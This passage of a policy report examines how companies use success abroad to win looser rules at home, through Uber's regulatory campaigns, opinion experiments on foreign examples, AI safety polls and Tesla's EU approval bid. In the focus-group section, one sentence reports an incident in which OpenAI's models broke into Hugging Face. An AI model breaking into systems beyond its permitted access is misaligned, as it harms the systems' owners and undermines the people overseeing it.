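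The states with petitions also passed stricter laws. Wen and colleagues counted how many of four requirements each state adopted, all of which the taxi trade wanted and the ride-hailing companies opposed: insurance above the level agreed with the insurers, fingerprint checks on drivers, a commercial licence and regular vehicle inspections. The count was about 75 per cent higher where the companies had mobilised their users. That amounts to roughly half a requirement, because the average state with a law had adopted only about 0.8 of the four by 2019.

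Lobbying had no such drawback for the companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in their share of a state's lobbyists was associated with an almost 50 per cent higher chance of legalisation and with laws about 20 per cent less strict. The companies' behaviour fits this result, since petitions peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply while the number of lobbyists kept growing.

Petitions may have led to stricter laws because users asked for things the companies did not want. Petitions were associated with stricter laws only where users could edit the message to their legislators, which they could in 54 per cent of cases. Wen and colleagues could not read the messages, so this explanation remains a guess. Where the press had reported more assaults and crashes, petitions did less to bring about legalisation and were associated with stricter laws.

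Uber chose where to run its petitions, and may have chosen states that were already close to passing a law. To allow for this, Wen and colleagues used protests by hosts on the home-rental site Airbnb to predict where Uber would campaign. This method works only if those protests had no other connection with ride-hailing law. Wen and colleagues concede that the two industries' fortunes may be linked, and they make no causal claim.

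### Forty large cities

Tzur (2019), in *Uber Über regulation?*, studied ride-hailing in the 40 largest American cities. An older theory of regulation predicts that a small, organised trade such as the taxi companies will defeat a scattered public. Taxi interests did limit acceptance of ride-hailing somewhat, but 31 of the 40 cities approved it.

According to Tzur, the companies organised their passengers, as Barry and Pollman's theory of regulatory entrepreneurship predicts. Tzur also found that cities rarely enforced their rules harshly, even while the companies were operating illegally. That makes the 31 approvals harder to interpret. Officials may have given way because the service was popular, but their leniency may also have allowed it to become popular in the first place. Looking at a government that enforced its law from early on helps separate these explanations.

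### UberPop in the Netherlands

The Dutch government at first tolerated Uber. When the company opened an expensive service with licensed drivers in Amsterdam in late 2012, the transport ministry overlooked some minor breaches of the taxi law. UberPop, which started in July 2014, was different because it let people without a taxi licence carry passengers in their own cars. In *Institutional entrepreneurship in the platform economy*, Pelzer, Frenken and Boon (2019) used 322 newspaper articles, along with interviews with officials, taxi representatives, journalists and experts, to reconstruct what followed. Uber did not give them an interview.

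This case comes closer to the two-step route than most of Uber's American campaigns, because Uber argued from its record abroad. It pointed to lower prices in the United States and sent the ministry a legal template taken directly from American state laws. Within the country, a survey Uber had commissioned showed high satisfaction, four newspaper journalists tried UberPop and praised its price and service, and more than 16,000 people signed the company's petition.

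The authorities enforced the law throughout. A court confirmed in December 2014 that UberPop was illegal. Inspectors fined drivers, and Uber paid the fines, but the drivers still risked a criminal record. In March 2015 officials raided Uber's Amsterdam headquarters.

In May 2015 the government announced a looser taxi law. Taxis would no longer need a meter or printed receipts, but drivers would still need a licence, and their cars would still need a special number plate and an on-board computer that recorded trips and working hours. Parliament also voted to let cities suspend the rules for experiments, a concession that Uber's lobbying probably helped to win. By February 2019 no city had used this power for UberPop. Uber had closed the service in November 2015, two months after announcing a cheap alternative that complied with the law.

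Pelzer and colleagues give several reasons for the failure. Uber launched, lobbied, petitioned and tried to negotiate all at once, without first winning agreement that the service was a good idea. Because it kept UberPop running, the debate was about whether the company was breaking the law, and the ministry refused to treat it as a partner. Established taxi companies had better access to the ministry. Officials also remembered violent conflicts between taxi drivers in Amsterdam, and had spent heavily on the on-board computers that Uber wanted to abolish. Dutch cities relied more on bicycles and public transport than American cities did, so they had less demand for taxis of any kind.

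Pelzer and colleagues suggest that Uber might have done better if it had suspended UberPop after the court ruling and asked for a place in the talks. That is possible, but in most American states Uber also launched first and lobbied while operating, and it won, so its lack of tact cannot fully explain its failure here. The consistent enforcement and the single national law look more important, though it is impossible to tell from one case how much each contributed.

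### Austin and London

Austin, Texas, also kept its rule requiring fingerprint checks on drivers. In May 2016 its voters rejected a proposal by Uber and Lyft to replace the checks, although the companies had spent more than $8 million on the campaign. Both companies left the city. Lyft had already left Houston over similar requirements, as Mathew and Neeley (2017) report in a paper for a Texas advocacy group that favoured lighter rules.

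Supporters of the companies then cited results from elsewhere to argue against Austin's rule. The Hill's *When you drive out ride-sharing, you drive out freedom and innovation*, an opinion piece, cited a study in which drunk-driving rates fell by 15 to 62 per cent after Uber entered a city. It added that drunk-driving arrests in Austin had risen by 7.5 per cent in the weeks after the companies left. The arrest figure is weak evidence, because if police would normally make 400 such arrests in that time, chance alone could easily move the number by 7.5 per cent.

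In May 2017, a Texas law gave the state sole power over ride-hailing and did not require fingerprints. Uber and Lyft returned to Austin. This episode meets all five parts of the test if a city can count as a home jurisdiction. However, the companies' lobbying and a legislature already inclined to limit city regulation may explain the result even if the safety figures had no effect.

London made Uber accept the city's terms to keep operating. In September 2017 Transport for London, which licenses private-hire companies, refused to renew Uber's licence because of how it reported serious crimes and checked its drivers. More than 850,000 people signed a petition in protest, but the regulator did not back down. Uber, which could keep operating during its appeal, changed its practices. In June 2018 a court gave it a licence for only fifteen months, with conditions that included regular independent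 reports. The regulator refused renewal again in 2019, after finding that unauthorised drivers had used other people's accounts for at least 14,000 trips, and a court restored the licence the following year.

Other restrictions have lasted too. Public First's *Ridesharing in Review*, an Uber-branded 2026 report, criticizes Catalonia for still setting a minimum length for ride-hailing vehicles, a rule it says has little proven safety benefit.

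### Whether the taxi rules deserved to go

Many of the rules that Uber defeated had done more for taxi owners than for passengers. In cities that capped the number of taxis, licences could be very expensive, and people waited a long time for a cab. In a review of the economic research, Hall reports an estimate that Uber's cheapest service was worth $6.8 billion more to American passengers in 2015 than they paid for it, or about $1.60 in extra value for each dollar they spent.

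In *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking*, Kang makes a democratic argument close to Thierer's, that Uber exposed decades-old taxi rules to public judgement by launching first. Kang does not think the public will always side with the company, and Austin's referendum supports this view.

The effect on safety is much less clear, even after billions of trips. *The Cost of Convenience* associates the arrival of ride-hailing with about 3 per cent more traffic deaths, but economists with access to Uber's trip records found that it had reduced alcohol-related traffic deaths by 6.1 per cent. They also showed that the date Uber entered a city, which most researchers had relied on, is a very poor measure of how much people used it. The public could see within a week that a ride was cheap and prompt, but working out whether it made the roads safer took years and required data that the company controlled.

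### What separated the successes from the failures

The level of government that made the rules seems to have mattered most. In the United States, a company that lost in a city could try again in the state capital, where the taxi companies were weaker. Pelzer and colleagues cite earlier work by Tzur showing that taxi companies tended to succeed in restricting ride-hailing only where cities made the rules. Dutch taxi law was already national, so Uber had no higher domestic legislature to appeal to. Uber also got little help from the European Union, whose highest court ruled in December 2017 that the company's service with unlicensed drivers was a transport service, which left national governments free to regulate it.

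Some state governments were slow to side with the companies. New York did not allow ride-hailing outside New York City until 2017, and it let large cities and counties opt out. A poll that April found at least 72 per cent support in every region of the state, according to the Mercatus Center, another free-market group. Most people upstate could not yet use the service where they lived, so they must have formed their opinion from trips elsewhere or from what others told them. The poll is some of the best evidence from ride-hailing that a product can win support where it is not sold.

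Enforcement mattered because it decided whether the service could grow. Dutch drivers had a personal reason to stop, whereas the authorities in most large American cities left drivers alone. But enforcement did not save Austin's rule once the state took over regulation. Uber's method has another limit, Kang points out, because popularity puts pressure on elected officials but helps little against a competitor or an injured customer who has a right to sue. Taxi companies did sue, although American courts dismissed most of their claims.

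The quality of existing taxis probably affected how much people wanted an alternative. San Francisco's taxis were notoriously scarce, while in London Uber competed with cheap minicabs as well as black cabs. The Netherlands had opened its taxi market in 2000 to any driver who met the standards, so Uber could not present the licence as a way to limit the number of taxis. The Dutch journalists still preferred UberPop to ordinary taxis, but the better product did not lead to a change in the law.

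The number of users is the least reliable guide to the outcome. The Dutch petition had about one signature for every thousand inhabitants. London's had about one for every ten, although people from anywhere could sign it. London's regulator still insisted on its conditions. Across the American states, Wen and colleagues found no link between the number of signatures and either legalisation or the strictness of the law. Their signature counts were incomplete, but the result suggests that legislators responded more to the existence of a campaign than to its size.

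### Which of these differences carry over to AI

Of the ride-hailing companies' tactics, appealing to a higher level of government carries over most directly to AI. An AI company that loses in California can ask Congress to override the state's law, as Uber asked the Texas legislature to override Austin's. This would be harder with an EU law, because there is no legislature above the EU's.

The comparison with ride-hailing is weaker for enforcement. The Dutch authorities could stop UberPop because its drivers and office were in the Netherlands. When a company launches an AI system abroad, the home regulator can act only against those who bring it into the country, such as a hospital that uses an unlicensed scanning system.

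A poor legal alternative to a forbidden AI system is the equivalent of a poor taxi service. Patients who wait five weeks for a scan result have as much reason to complain as San Francisco's taxi passengers had. If a licensed system works nearly as well as the forbidden one, few people will campaign to allow the forbidden one.

If a safety rule keeps only an AI company's newest model out of the country, the company can still message everyone there who uses its older ones, an advantage that most offshore companies lack. Uber's experience suggests that some of those users would ask for more protection, though probably against dangers to themselves. Uber's passengers knew that a driver might assault them or crash. A person who uses a chatbot to write letters has little reason to think about someone else using the same model to attack a power grid. A petition from AI users might therefore loosen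 a safety rule without adding safeguards like those some American states imposed on Uber.

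## Surveys and experiments on whether foreign success changes opinion

A 2017 poll found that most people in upstate New York wanted ride-hailing before it was available there, but the poll could not show what had persuaded them. Survey experiments can show what persuades people, because researchers give different facts to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Such experiments have found that Americans support a policy more when they learn that other countries have it, which is evidence for part of the second step of the two-step route. No published study seems to have tested the whole step for AI by telling people that a system their country blocks has done well abroad and asking whether the rule blocking it should be removed.

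### Telling voters what other countries do

Katerina Linos, a law professor at Berkeley, asked a representative sample of Americans about two proposals, universal health care and paid maternity leave. One group saw only the proposal. The others also learned that Canada had adopted it, that most Western countries had adopted it, that the United Nations recommended it, or that American experts recommended it.

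Support rose when people heard about other Western countries or the UN, even for proposals that openly required higher taxes. According to Goodman (2013), in *Linos Book Symposium*, hearing that most Western countries had maternity leave increased support for it by 30 per cent among people who said they knew little about the subject and by 16 per cent among those who said they knew a lot. Republicans responded more than Democrats.

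Linos thinks that foreign adoption reassures voters that a proposal is mainstream and not a reckless experiment. Brown (2013), in *Book Review*, points out that in Linos's account this works even when nobody has tested the policy. Goodman suspects that voters are simply conforming, partly because poorly informed people changed their views no more than well-informed ones in the health care experiment. Linos (2013), replying in the same symposium, suggests that the public had debated health care so much that everyone already knew a good deal about it, and accepts that both mechanisms may play a part. The difference matters for the two-step route because people looking for evidence should change their minds again if the news from abroad turns bad, while people who are conforming may care only about how many countries have gone ahead.

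Linos told respondents that other countries had a policy, but not how well it had worked. She also asked about adding a benefit, whereas the two-step route aims to remove a protection. Mackin, Spelman and Waytz did test success stories about other countries' policies, and found that these stories make people more likely to support similar policies in the United States.

The choice of country probably matters too. Brewster (2013), in *Linos Book Symposium*, explains that in Linos's theory voters have little time for policy and look mainly at large, wealthy neighbours. If so, results from a private zone in Honduras should impress Americans less than results from Canada. A company picks its host for loose rules, and the loosest rules may be in places that voters at home don't take as a model. Campaigners can sometimes still use a distant country as an example, as Senator Olympia Snowe did when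 she argued for family leave by saying that even South Africa had a more progressive policy than the United States.

Brewster doubts that the theory extends far beyond social policy. Monetary policy is just as hard for voters to judge, yet many Europeans reject the German model.

### When news from abroad backfires

The same foreign news can shift public opinion in opposite directions in different places. *What Do Voters Learn from Foreign News?* describes matching experiments in Taiwan and Japan, in which randomly chosen people read about South Korea's trade agreement with China and then said whether their own government should sign one. The news cut opposition by 6 percentage points in Taiwan and raised it by about 8 in Japan. The results suggest that the difference comes from people's existing views about which countries were their peers.

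*The Geopolitics of Diffusion* similarly proposes that people's willingness to copy a policy depends on whether they see the other country as a friend or a rival. This makes the effect of comparisons with China, the most common in American debates about AI, harder to predict. News that a Chinese hospital reads scans in two days could make Americans want the same service or want to keep Chinese methods out.

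Good news about something people already distrust can also backfire. In experiments between 2018 and 2022, Alfaro, Chen and Chor gave Americans short statements of research findings (*Can Evidence-Based Information Shift Preferences Towards Trade Policy?*). Reading that trade had cost manufacturing jobs raised support for limits on trade. So did reading that trade had created other jobs or lowered prices, particularly among Republicans.

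### What people can see across a state border

In *The Social Contagion Model*, Julianna Pacheco studied real laws instead of invented proposals. In her model, people see a policy in another state and come to support it, and their own officials then adopt it or risk losing office. She found evidence for both stages in American anti-smoking laws, using data on individuals and on whole states. This was not a randomised experiment, so some of the pattern could come from changes neighbouring states shared, such as a general decline in smoking.

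Smoking bans suit this process unusually well. Pacheco told the University of Michigan that they are easy to understand and experience directly. Harper (2025) found that Americans mostly know about other states' policies when those policies are simple or easy to see. Support also rises more when the adopting state is a neighbour or seems similar to their own.

The process Pacheco describes could spread the removal of AI safety rules more easily than their adoption, at least until there is an accident. Visitors to a smoke-free restaurant notice the benefit of the smoking ban. In a place without an AI safety rule, they notice the benefits of not having it, such as a quick scan result or a more capable assistant, but they don't see the danger the rule is meant to prevent, perhaps a rare cyberattack, unless it happens.

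### Stories against statistics

Offshore results usually reach the public as stories, while a regulator's objections tend to rest on statistics. Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have compared how persuasive the two are. Allen's meta-analysis of 15 investigations found statistics slightly more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.101. This is roughly equivalent to statistics persuading 55 people in a hundred and stories persuading 45.

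The average does not hold for every subject. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) pooled 61 papers and found that stories were more persuasive than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, as with a severe threat, a health issue or something that affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, the issue was unrelated to health or it affected other people.

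A cancer patient's account of treatment abroad clearly belongs in the first group. The selection effect in such accounts, calculated earlier, is therefore likely to mislead people most in medicine, where they are least inclined to prefer the figures that would correct it. An AI model that writes better software stirs less emotion, so a table of test results might persuade people more than a testimonial would.

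*The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015) pooled studies of health campaigns and found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, but stories had more on what people intended to do. If the same is true in politics, a regulator could win the argument about whether a treatment works and still receive many complaints. In the condition H > L + C, the statistics would keep H high while the stories raised C, the political cost of keeping the rule. But intending to have a health check is quite different from intending to write to a legislator.

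Frightening stories also change opinion. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) found in a meta-analysis of environmental messages that stories made people see more risk, especially on video. One clearly filmed accident in the host jurisdiction could build more support for a safety rule than years of official warnings.

### Polls on AI safety and competition with China

In the largest recent experiment on AI regulation, participants clearly preferred safety over innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person chose between pairs of invented proposals for governing AI in the workplace, policing or war. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the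 rules were national or international. This let the researchers measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China.

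The 12-point gap means that people chose safety about 56 per cent of the time and innovation about 44, so switching six choices in every hundred would close it. The shift in Taiwan was also six points, which suggests that foreign news would not need an unusually large effect to matter, although opposition to a trade deal and choices between AI proposals are different measures. Lundgren and Tallberg expect opinion to change as people experience AI's effects, and compare AI to nuclear power, where major events have moved public opinion.

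In an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered American voters, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). More Republicans chose stricter rules than opposed them. A March 2025 poll of 2,299 voters had similar results, but most of those voters also wanted the United States to stay ahead. RAND separately asked people to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10 and reported that a majority saw it as crucial.

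Some of these polls come from groups with an interest in the result. In March, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported on a poll commissioned by a coalition of actors, musicians and writers. It found more support for guardrails than for staying ahead of China. An undated poll by America's New Majority Project reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the threat of Chinese leadership can soften support for restrictions, though only a minority of respondents wanted rapid development.

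Surveys in which people choose between safety and the lead over China show that support for rules persists despite the trade-off. They don't show how much the argument about China reduces that support, because measuring this would require a comparison group that never heard the argument. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 experiment, early in the public debate, that varied what Americans read about an AI arms race with China. Most of the messages had little effect.

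The argument has worked better on the president than on voters. Donald Trump cancelled the signing ceremony for an order on testing powerful AI models hours before it was due to start, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the order he signed two weeks later asked for voluntary government testing 30 days before release instead of 90. This suggests, as do the decisions on perpetual futures, that a company using the two-step route may not need to persuade the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did.

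Officials also respond to success elsewhere. *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* reports two experiments in which American municipal officials read about other cities' policies on zoning and home foreclosures. Officials whose ideology inclined them against a policy were less willing to learn more about it, but stressing its success, or saying that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere, could overcome this reluctance.

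### Experiments with good and bad news about AI

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's environmental effects. The positive messages lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidies. This is the closest published evidence on AI for the second step, domestic political pressure, but the messages did not describe benefits in another country or a safety rule that was holding a product back.

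Using AI seems to make people like it more. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 British adults try generative AI, and those people became more positive about it. They also became more supportive of progressive social policy, so liking the technology did not make them want less from government. An offshore launch does not give most people at home the experience of using the AI.

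Bad news about AI can strengthen support for regulating it. *AI message testing August 2026* describes focus groups that heard arguments for regulation. In the first round, participants dismissed predictions of disaster as conjecture. For the second, Engagious replaced quotations from AI company leaders with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and found it much more persuasive. Focus groups are small and the two rounds were not a randomised comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Most participants had not heard of the incident, although it had alarmed specialists, and a success abroad could go unnoticed just as easily.

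### The experiment that would test the route

A direct test could use the invented scanning system. All participants would read that their country's regulator has refused to license it, and why. Researchers would then randomly assign them to one of six groups.

| Group | What people also read |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing more |
| Permission | Country B allows the system |
| Testimonial | B allows it, and a patient says it found a tumour her own hospital had missed |
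| Testimonial and no benefit | The same story, plus results for all patients and a matched comparison group, showing no improvement in survival |
| Testimonial and real benefit | The same story, plus results showing that more patients survived |
| Accident | B allows it, and a patient died after it missed a tumour |

Participants would then say whether to keep, loosen or drop the rule. They would also estimate the harm it prevents and the benefit it denies, which would show whether a change of mind came from H or from L. Offering to send a real message to a legislator would measure C better than asking about intentions. The experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in support from 56 to 50 per cent, and about 4,300 in each group for a fall of three points.

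Comparing the permission group with the baseline would repeat Linos's test for a safety rule, and adding the testimonial would show how much a story adds to the effect. The most important comparison is between the two groups given full results. If support for the rule fell equally in both, pressure from abroad would remove good rules as readily as bad ones. If it fell only in the group whose results showed that patients had benefited, the route would correct regulators' mistakes, as Thierer expects, provided that someone collects and publishes the full results.

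A second version should replace the scanner with a frontier model that the home country blocks until its developer has tested it for dangerous abilities. The benefits would be everyday conveniences, and the harm would be rare and fall mostly on people who had never used the model. Researchers could also tell respondents that the host country is Canada, Honduras or China, to see whether a backlash like the one in Japan occurs here.

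Any effect might fade within weeks or disappear once people hear the regulator's reply, so researchers should show half of each group the reply and question everyone again a month later. They should also show the same material to legislators and their staff, since the public may never hear about the launch.

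## Self-driving systems: approval sought on the strength of driving elsewhere

Tesla's campaign to sell its driving system in Europe is the most complete example so far of an AI product taking the two-step route. In 2025, Tesla's North American customers drove about 1.9 billion miles using the system, while European rules kept it from customers in Europe. Tesla cited this record to European regulators as a reason to approve the system. By early December 2026, the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries had approved it, and EU member states could vote on 15 December on approving it for the whole bloc.

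Tesla's system steers, brakes and accelerates on most kinds of road, but the driver must keep watching and stays legally responsible. Tesla renamed it from Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, to Tesla Assisted Driving after European officials objected that the old name was misleading. A neural network trained to imitate good human driving chooses the car's path. Tesla argues that the system is therefore a poor fit for rules written for more predictable software.

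### One national approval, then a vote

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them once they are on the road. In the EU, a national authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it. EU rules allow hands-free systems like Tesla's on highways but prohibit them on busier urban roads, as Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* explains.

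Tesla therefore asked for exemptions from UN Regulation 171, the driver-assistance standard that the EU applies. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online collection of evidence named after the relevant clause of EU law, lists five requests. Two of them, one for highways and one for other roads, would let the car begin manoeuvres such as lane changes without telling drivers to put their hands on the wheel. The other three would let the car begin a manoeuvre just after warning an inattentive driver, corner harder than the standard allows, and sometimes exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic.

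One country's authority tests the system and can grant an exemption for that country's roads, which other EU member states can then recognise. The first country also applies to the European Commission for an EU-wide exemption, and a committee of national representatives votes on it. ArenaEV describes Tesla's plan as a domino effect, in which one national exemption quickly leads to others.

Tesla submitted its application to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, in late 2024. RDW had approved the company's earlier Autopilot system in 2015, when there were no clear rules for such systems. Swedish officials have since said that RDW and Tesla "creatively interpreted" the rules at the time, according to Dutch News' *Tesla's Autopilot "approved in Netherlands through loophole"* (2025).

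### Owners who had already paid

Unlike most companies that launch abroad first, Tesla already had many customers in Europe, some of whom had paid in advance for a feature they could not use. One of them, Alexander Kristensen from Sweden, flew to Austin, Texas, in July 2025 to try it. He posted that the system had made him a better driver than the average American, then lobbied officials in Stockholm to allow tests (Fortune, 2025). The patient from country A does much the same in the invented example.

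In November 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, encouraged European customers to pressure their regulators. On 22 November the company asked owners on X to thank RDW for its approval schedule. RDW replied that the schedule only required Tesla to demonstrate in February 2026 that the system met the standards. It asked people to stop writing, because their messages took up customer service time and would have "no impact whatsoever" on the schedule.

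Norwegian regulators had the same problem. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* quotes an owner who warned them that refusing approval could cost lives. Stein-Helge Mundal, of the Norwegian Public Roads Administration, complained that his colleagues would have to spend a lot of effort answering "misled consumers". Ivan Komusanac, a Tesla policy manager, apologised to him and admitted that such emails usually did not help. Tesla's supporters were writing to officials who did not depend on votes, unlike the legislators to whom Uber had sent its users' petitions.

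### The Dutch review

RDW announced its approval on 10 April 2026, after more than eighteen months of work. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 test runs by the authority and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in extreme weather. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven by test cars in Europe with data from recent Teslas without the system. It now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. In June, RDW said that nearly 40,000 cars had covered about 24 million kilometres on Dutch roads without relevant incidents.

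This review was much more demanding than any the offshore clinics had undergone. But RDW has not published the results, saying they contain commercial secrets. In April it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, and in June "at least as safe", but it released no data to support either statement. Oliver Carsten, a professor at the University of Leeds who has worked on European rules for automated driving, told Reuters he saw no reason the details could not be public.

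*Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports, based on emails that Reuters obtained, that Tesla repeatedly asked RDW to scale back its examination and had some success in setting the terms and methods of the tests. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company also balked at a bill of €365,000. Five specialists in autonomous-vehicle regulation read the emails and had doubts about RDW's impartiality. RDW replied that contact with manufacturers is routine during an assessment and doesn't affect its independence. The emails are good evidence of pressure, but only the unpublished test results could show whether RDW lowered its standards in response.

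### Followers and sceptics

Four days after the Dutch announcement, Komusanac was lobbying Swedish officials to approve the system, before they had seen any documents about it. Lithuania, Estonia, Belgium and Denmark were among the first countries to follow the Dutch. By late November nearly a dozen countries had approved the system, the most populous being Italy, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). An Estonian official shared the common worry about speeding, but told Just Auto that Estonia had approved the system because drivers remain responsible.

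Greece made the clearest use of offshore results. In May, a Greek regulator explained why the country aimed to approve the system, citing data "from the other side of the Atlantic" that showed a large fall in accidents. Reuters could not establish whether the data came from Tesla (*Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators*, 2026).

Other officials were sceptical of particular features. Hans Nordin, an investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency, was "quite surprised" to learn that Tesla let the car speed. Jukka Juhola, of Finland's transport agency, asked whether the company was really introducing hands-free driving on icy roads with a limit of 80 kilometres an hour. Several regulators admired the driving itself, and a Danish official wrote that the cars had coped very well with rush hour in Copenhagen.

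Sweden's road administration advised its government's representative to vote against the system unless Tesla removed the speeding function. In its letter, which Just Auto quotes, the administration warned that cars designed to exceed speed limits would undermine both the law and the expected safety benefits of automation. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in June an official there still understood that Sweden would vote yes only if Tesla removed the function, although the agency that casts the vote had not settled its position.

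### The vote and the two large countries

Approval for the whole EU needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states (55 per cent), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The two thresholds prevent either a few large countries or many small ones from deciding for everyone. Most of the countries that approved the system early were small. Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's people, so if both had held out, they could have blocked approval with the support of two countries the size of Sweden and Finland.

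Both changed position after Tesla modified the product. Germany's transport ministry met the company in September 2026 and agreed that the car could drive up to 10 per cent above the speed limit. Tesla also offered to drop the name Full Self-Driving. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that the transport minister, Steffen Bilger, called for fast approval across the EU on 6 October.

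France's transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, said in July that France would not approve Tesla's system in its current form, because of speeding and weak checks of driver attention. In September France said it would run its own tests. On 4 December Tabarot announced that France would vote yes. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) adds that his ministry asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French roads.

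The committee had discussed the system at two earlier meetings without voting, and the Commission moved the next meeting from 1 to 15 December. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the Commission has also confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before approval. Musk told shareholders on 3 December that he expected approval within the month. French and German support makes approval much more likely, but Germany, France and Italy together have a little under half of the EU's population, so Tesla still needs the support of many other countries. A country that allows the system at home does not have to vote for it in Brussels. Estonia had not decided in June.

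Claims Journal reports that a rejection would cancel the national approvals. But RDW said in November 2025 that, without a majority, the exemption would stay valid in the Netherlands and other countries could still decide for themselves.

### What Tesla's figures can support

Komusanac sent the Swedish regulators slides that said Teslas using the system travel more than seven times farther between crashes than the average American driver, and that the system could have saved 32,000 lives and prevented 1.9 million injuries. Researchers told Reuters that the comparison was misleading. For Teslas, the company had counted only crashes severe enough to set off an airbag, but the figure for other vehicles included much milder ones. The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla and lacks many of its safety features. The estimate of 32,000 lives is based on Teslas replacing every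 vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles.

To see how much the first error can matter, suppose two groups of cars each drive 10 million miles and have ten crashes, two of which set off an airbag. If an analyst counts only the airbag crashes in the first group but all the crashes in the second, the first group appears to have one-fifth the crash rate of the second, although their records are identical.

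The evidence in the Article 39 collection is better. It compares cars using the system with manually driven Teslas that have modern safety features, on the same types of road in North America. Major collisions were 40 to 69 per cent less frequent with the system on, far less than the sevenfold benefit in the slides. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for weather, traffic or time of day, and that the figures do not show that the system caused the difference. The system will look safer than it is if owners switch it on in easy conditions and drive themselves through snowstorms.

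Very little European evidence existed at the time of the Dutch decision. Tesla's test cars drove about 756,000 miles in Europe with the system in 2025, roughly one mile for every 2,500 in North America. The company reports more than 793,000 European test miles in total, with no collisions caused by the system. Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that this was too few miles to compare crash rates. The drivers were also Tesla's own engineers, who know the system's weaknesses better than ordinary owners do. Because there were so few crashes, the company counted events such as hard braking, honking and failure to use the indicators. The researchers thought hard braking could be a reasonable sign of danger but honking was a poor one.

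In September 2026 Tesla published figures on driving by ordinary European owners. Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote* reports 12 collisions in more than 100 million kilometres driven with the system on in five countries, a rate 4.1 times lower than for manually driven Teslas. Allowing for chance, with so few collisions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 8 times lower. Even the low end of that range would be a substantial benefit, if drivers used the system in the same conditions in which others drove manually.

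If the system was on for all 100 million kilometres, the September figures imply a rate for manual driving of about one collision in 1.3 million miles. At that rate, the engineers would have had a better than even chance of covering the earlier 793,000 test miles without a collision even if the system made no difference.

Neither set of figures supports Tesla's claim that the system saves lives. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion kilometres driven, so ordinary drivers would probably cover 100 million kilometres without a death.

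### Two versions of the system

The American record is also hard to apply to Europe because, according to RDW, American and European cars run different software with different functions, and the two versions are "not comparable one-to-one". American drivers, unlike European ones, can choose among five driving modes, the most aggressive of which is called Mad Max. RDW says it relied on its own tests and on driving in Europe, not on external statistics. Norwegian officials, who have seen some of its data, told drivers that Tesla's published figures make the cars look safer than those data do.

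The difference between versions also weakens arguments based on American failures. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a group that campaigns for safer roads, pointed out that American regulators were investigating the system for running red lights and for failing to warn drivers when its cameras could not see properly. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) accepts that the European version is not identical, but argues that RDW should explain how it dealt with those faults. That seems fair, because a fault found in one version is a good reason to test the other for it, even though a low crash rate would be a poor reason to skip testing.

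ETSC's main objection applies to both versions. It says there is no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents any crashes that automatic emergency braking, already compulsory in new European cars, would not. It also fears that drivers will pay less attention as the system improves. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* (2026) cites American accident investigators, who found in March that such overreliance had contributed to two fatal crashes. A test by professional drivers would not reveal this danger, because complacency may take months to develop. Europe also has no equivalent body to investigate crashes across the bloc. ETSC asked ministers to wait for evidence from Dutch roads, which would have made the Netherlands a trial for the rest of Europe.

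### Whether the rule changed or the car did

Both the car and the rule have changed, and the car's changes are easier to measure. Tesla originally let drivers set the system to exceed the posted limit by up to 50 per cent, or 75 kilometres an hour in a 50 zone. It has cut the margin to 10 per cent, or 55, and tightened its monitoring of drivers. European officials won these concessions because Tesla needed their votes. The 10 per cent margin is also a compromise on the rule, since an outright ban on speeding would have been stricter.

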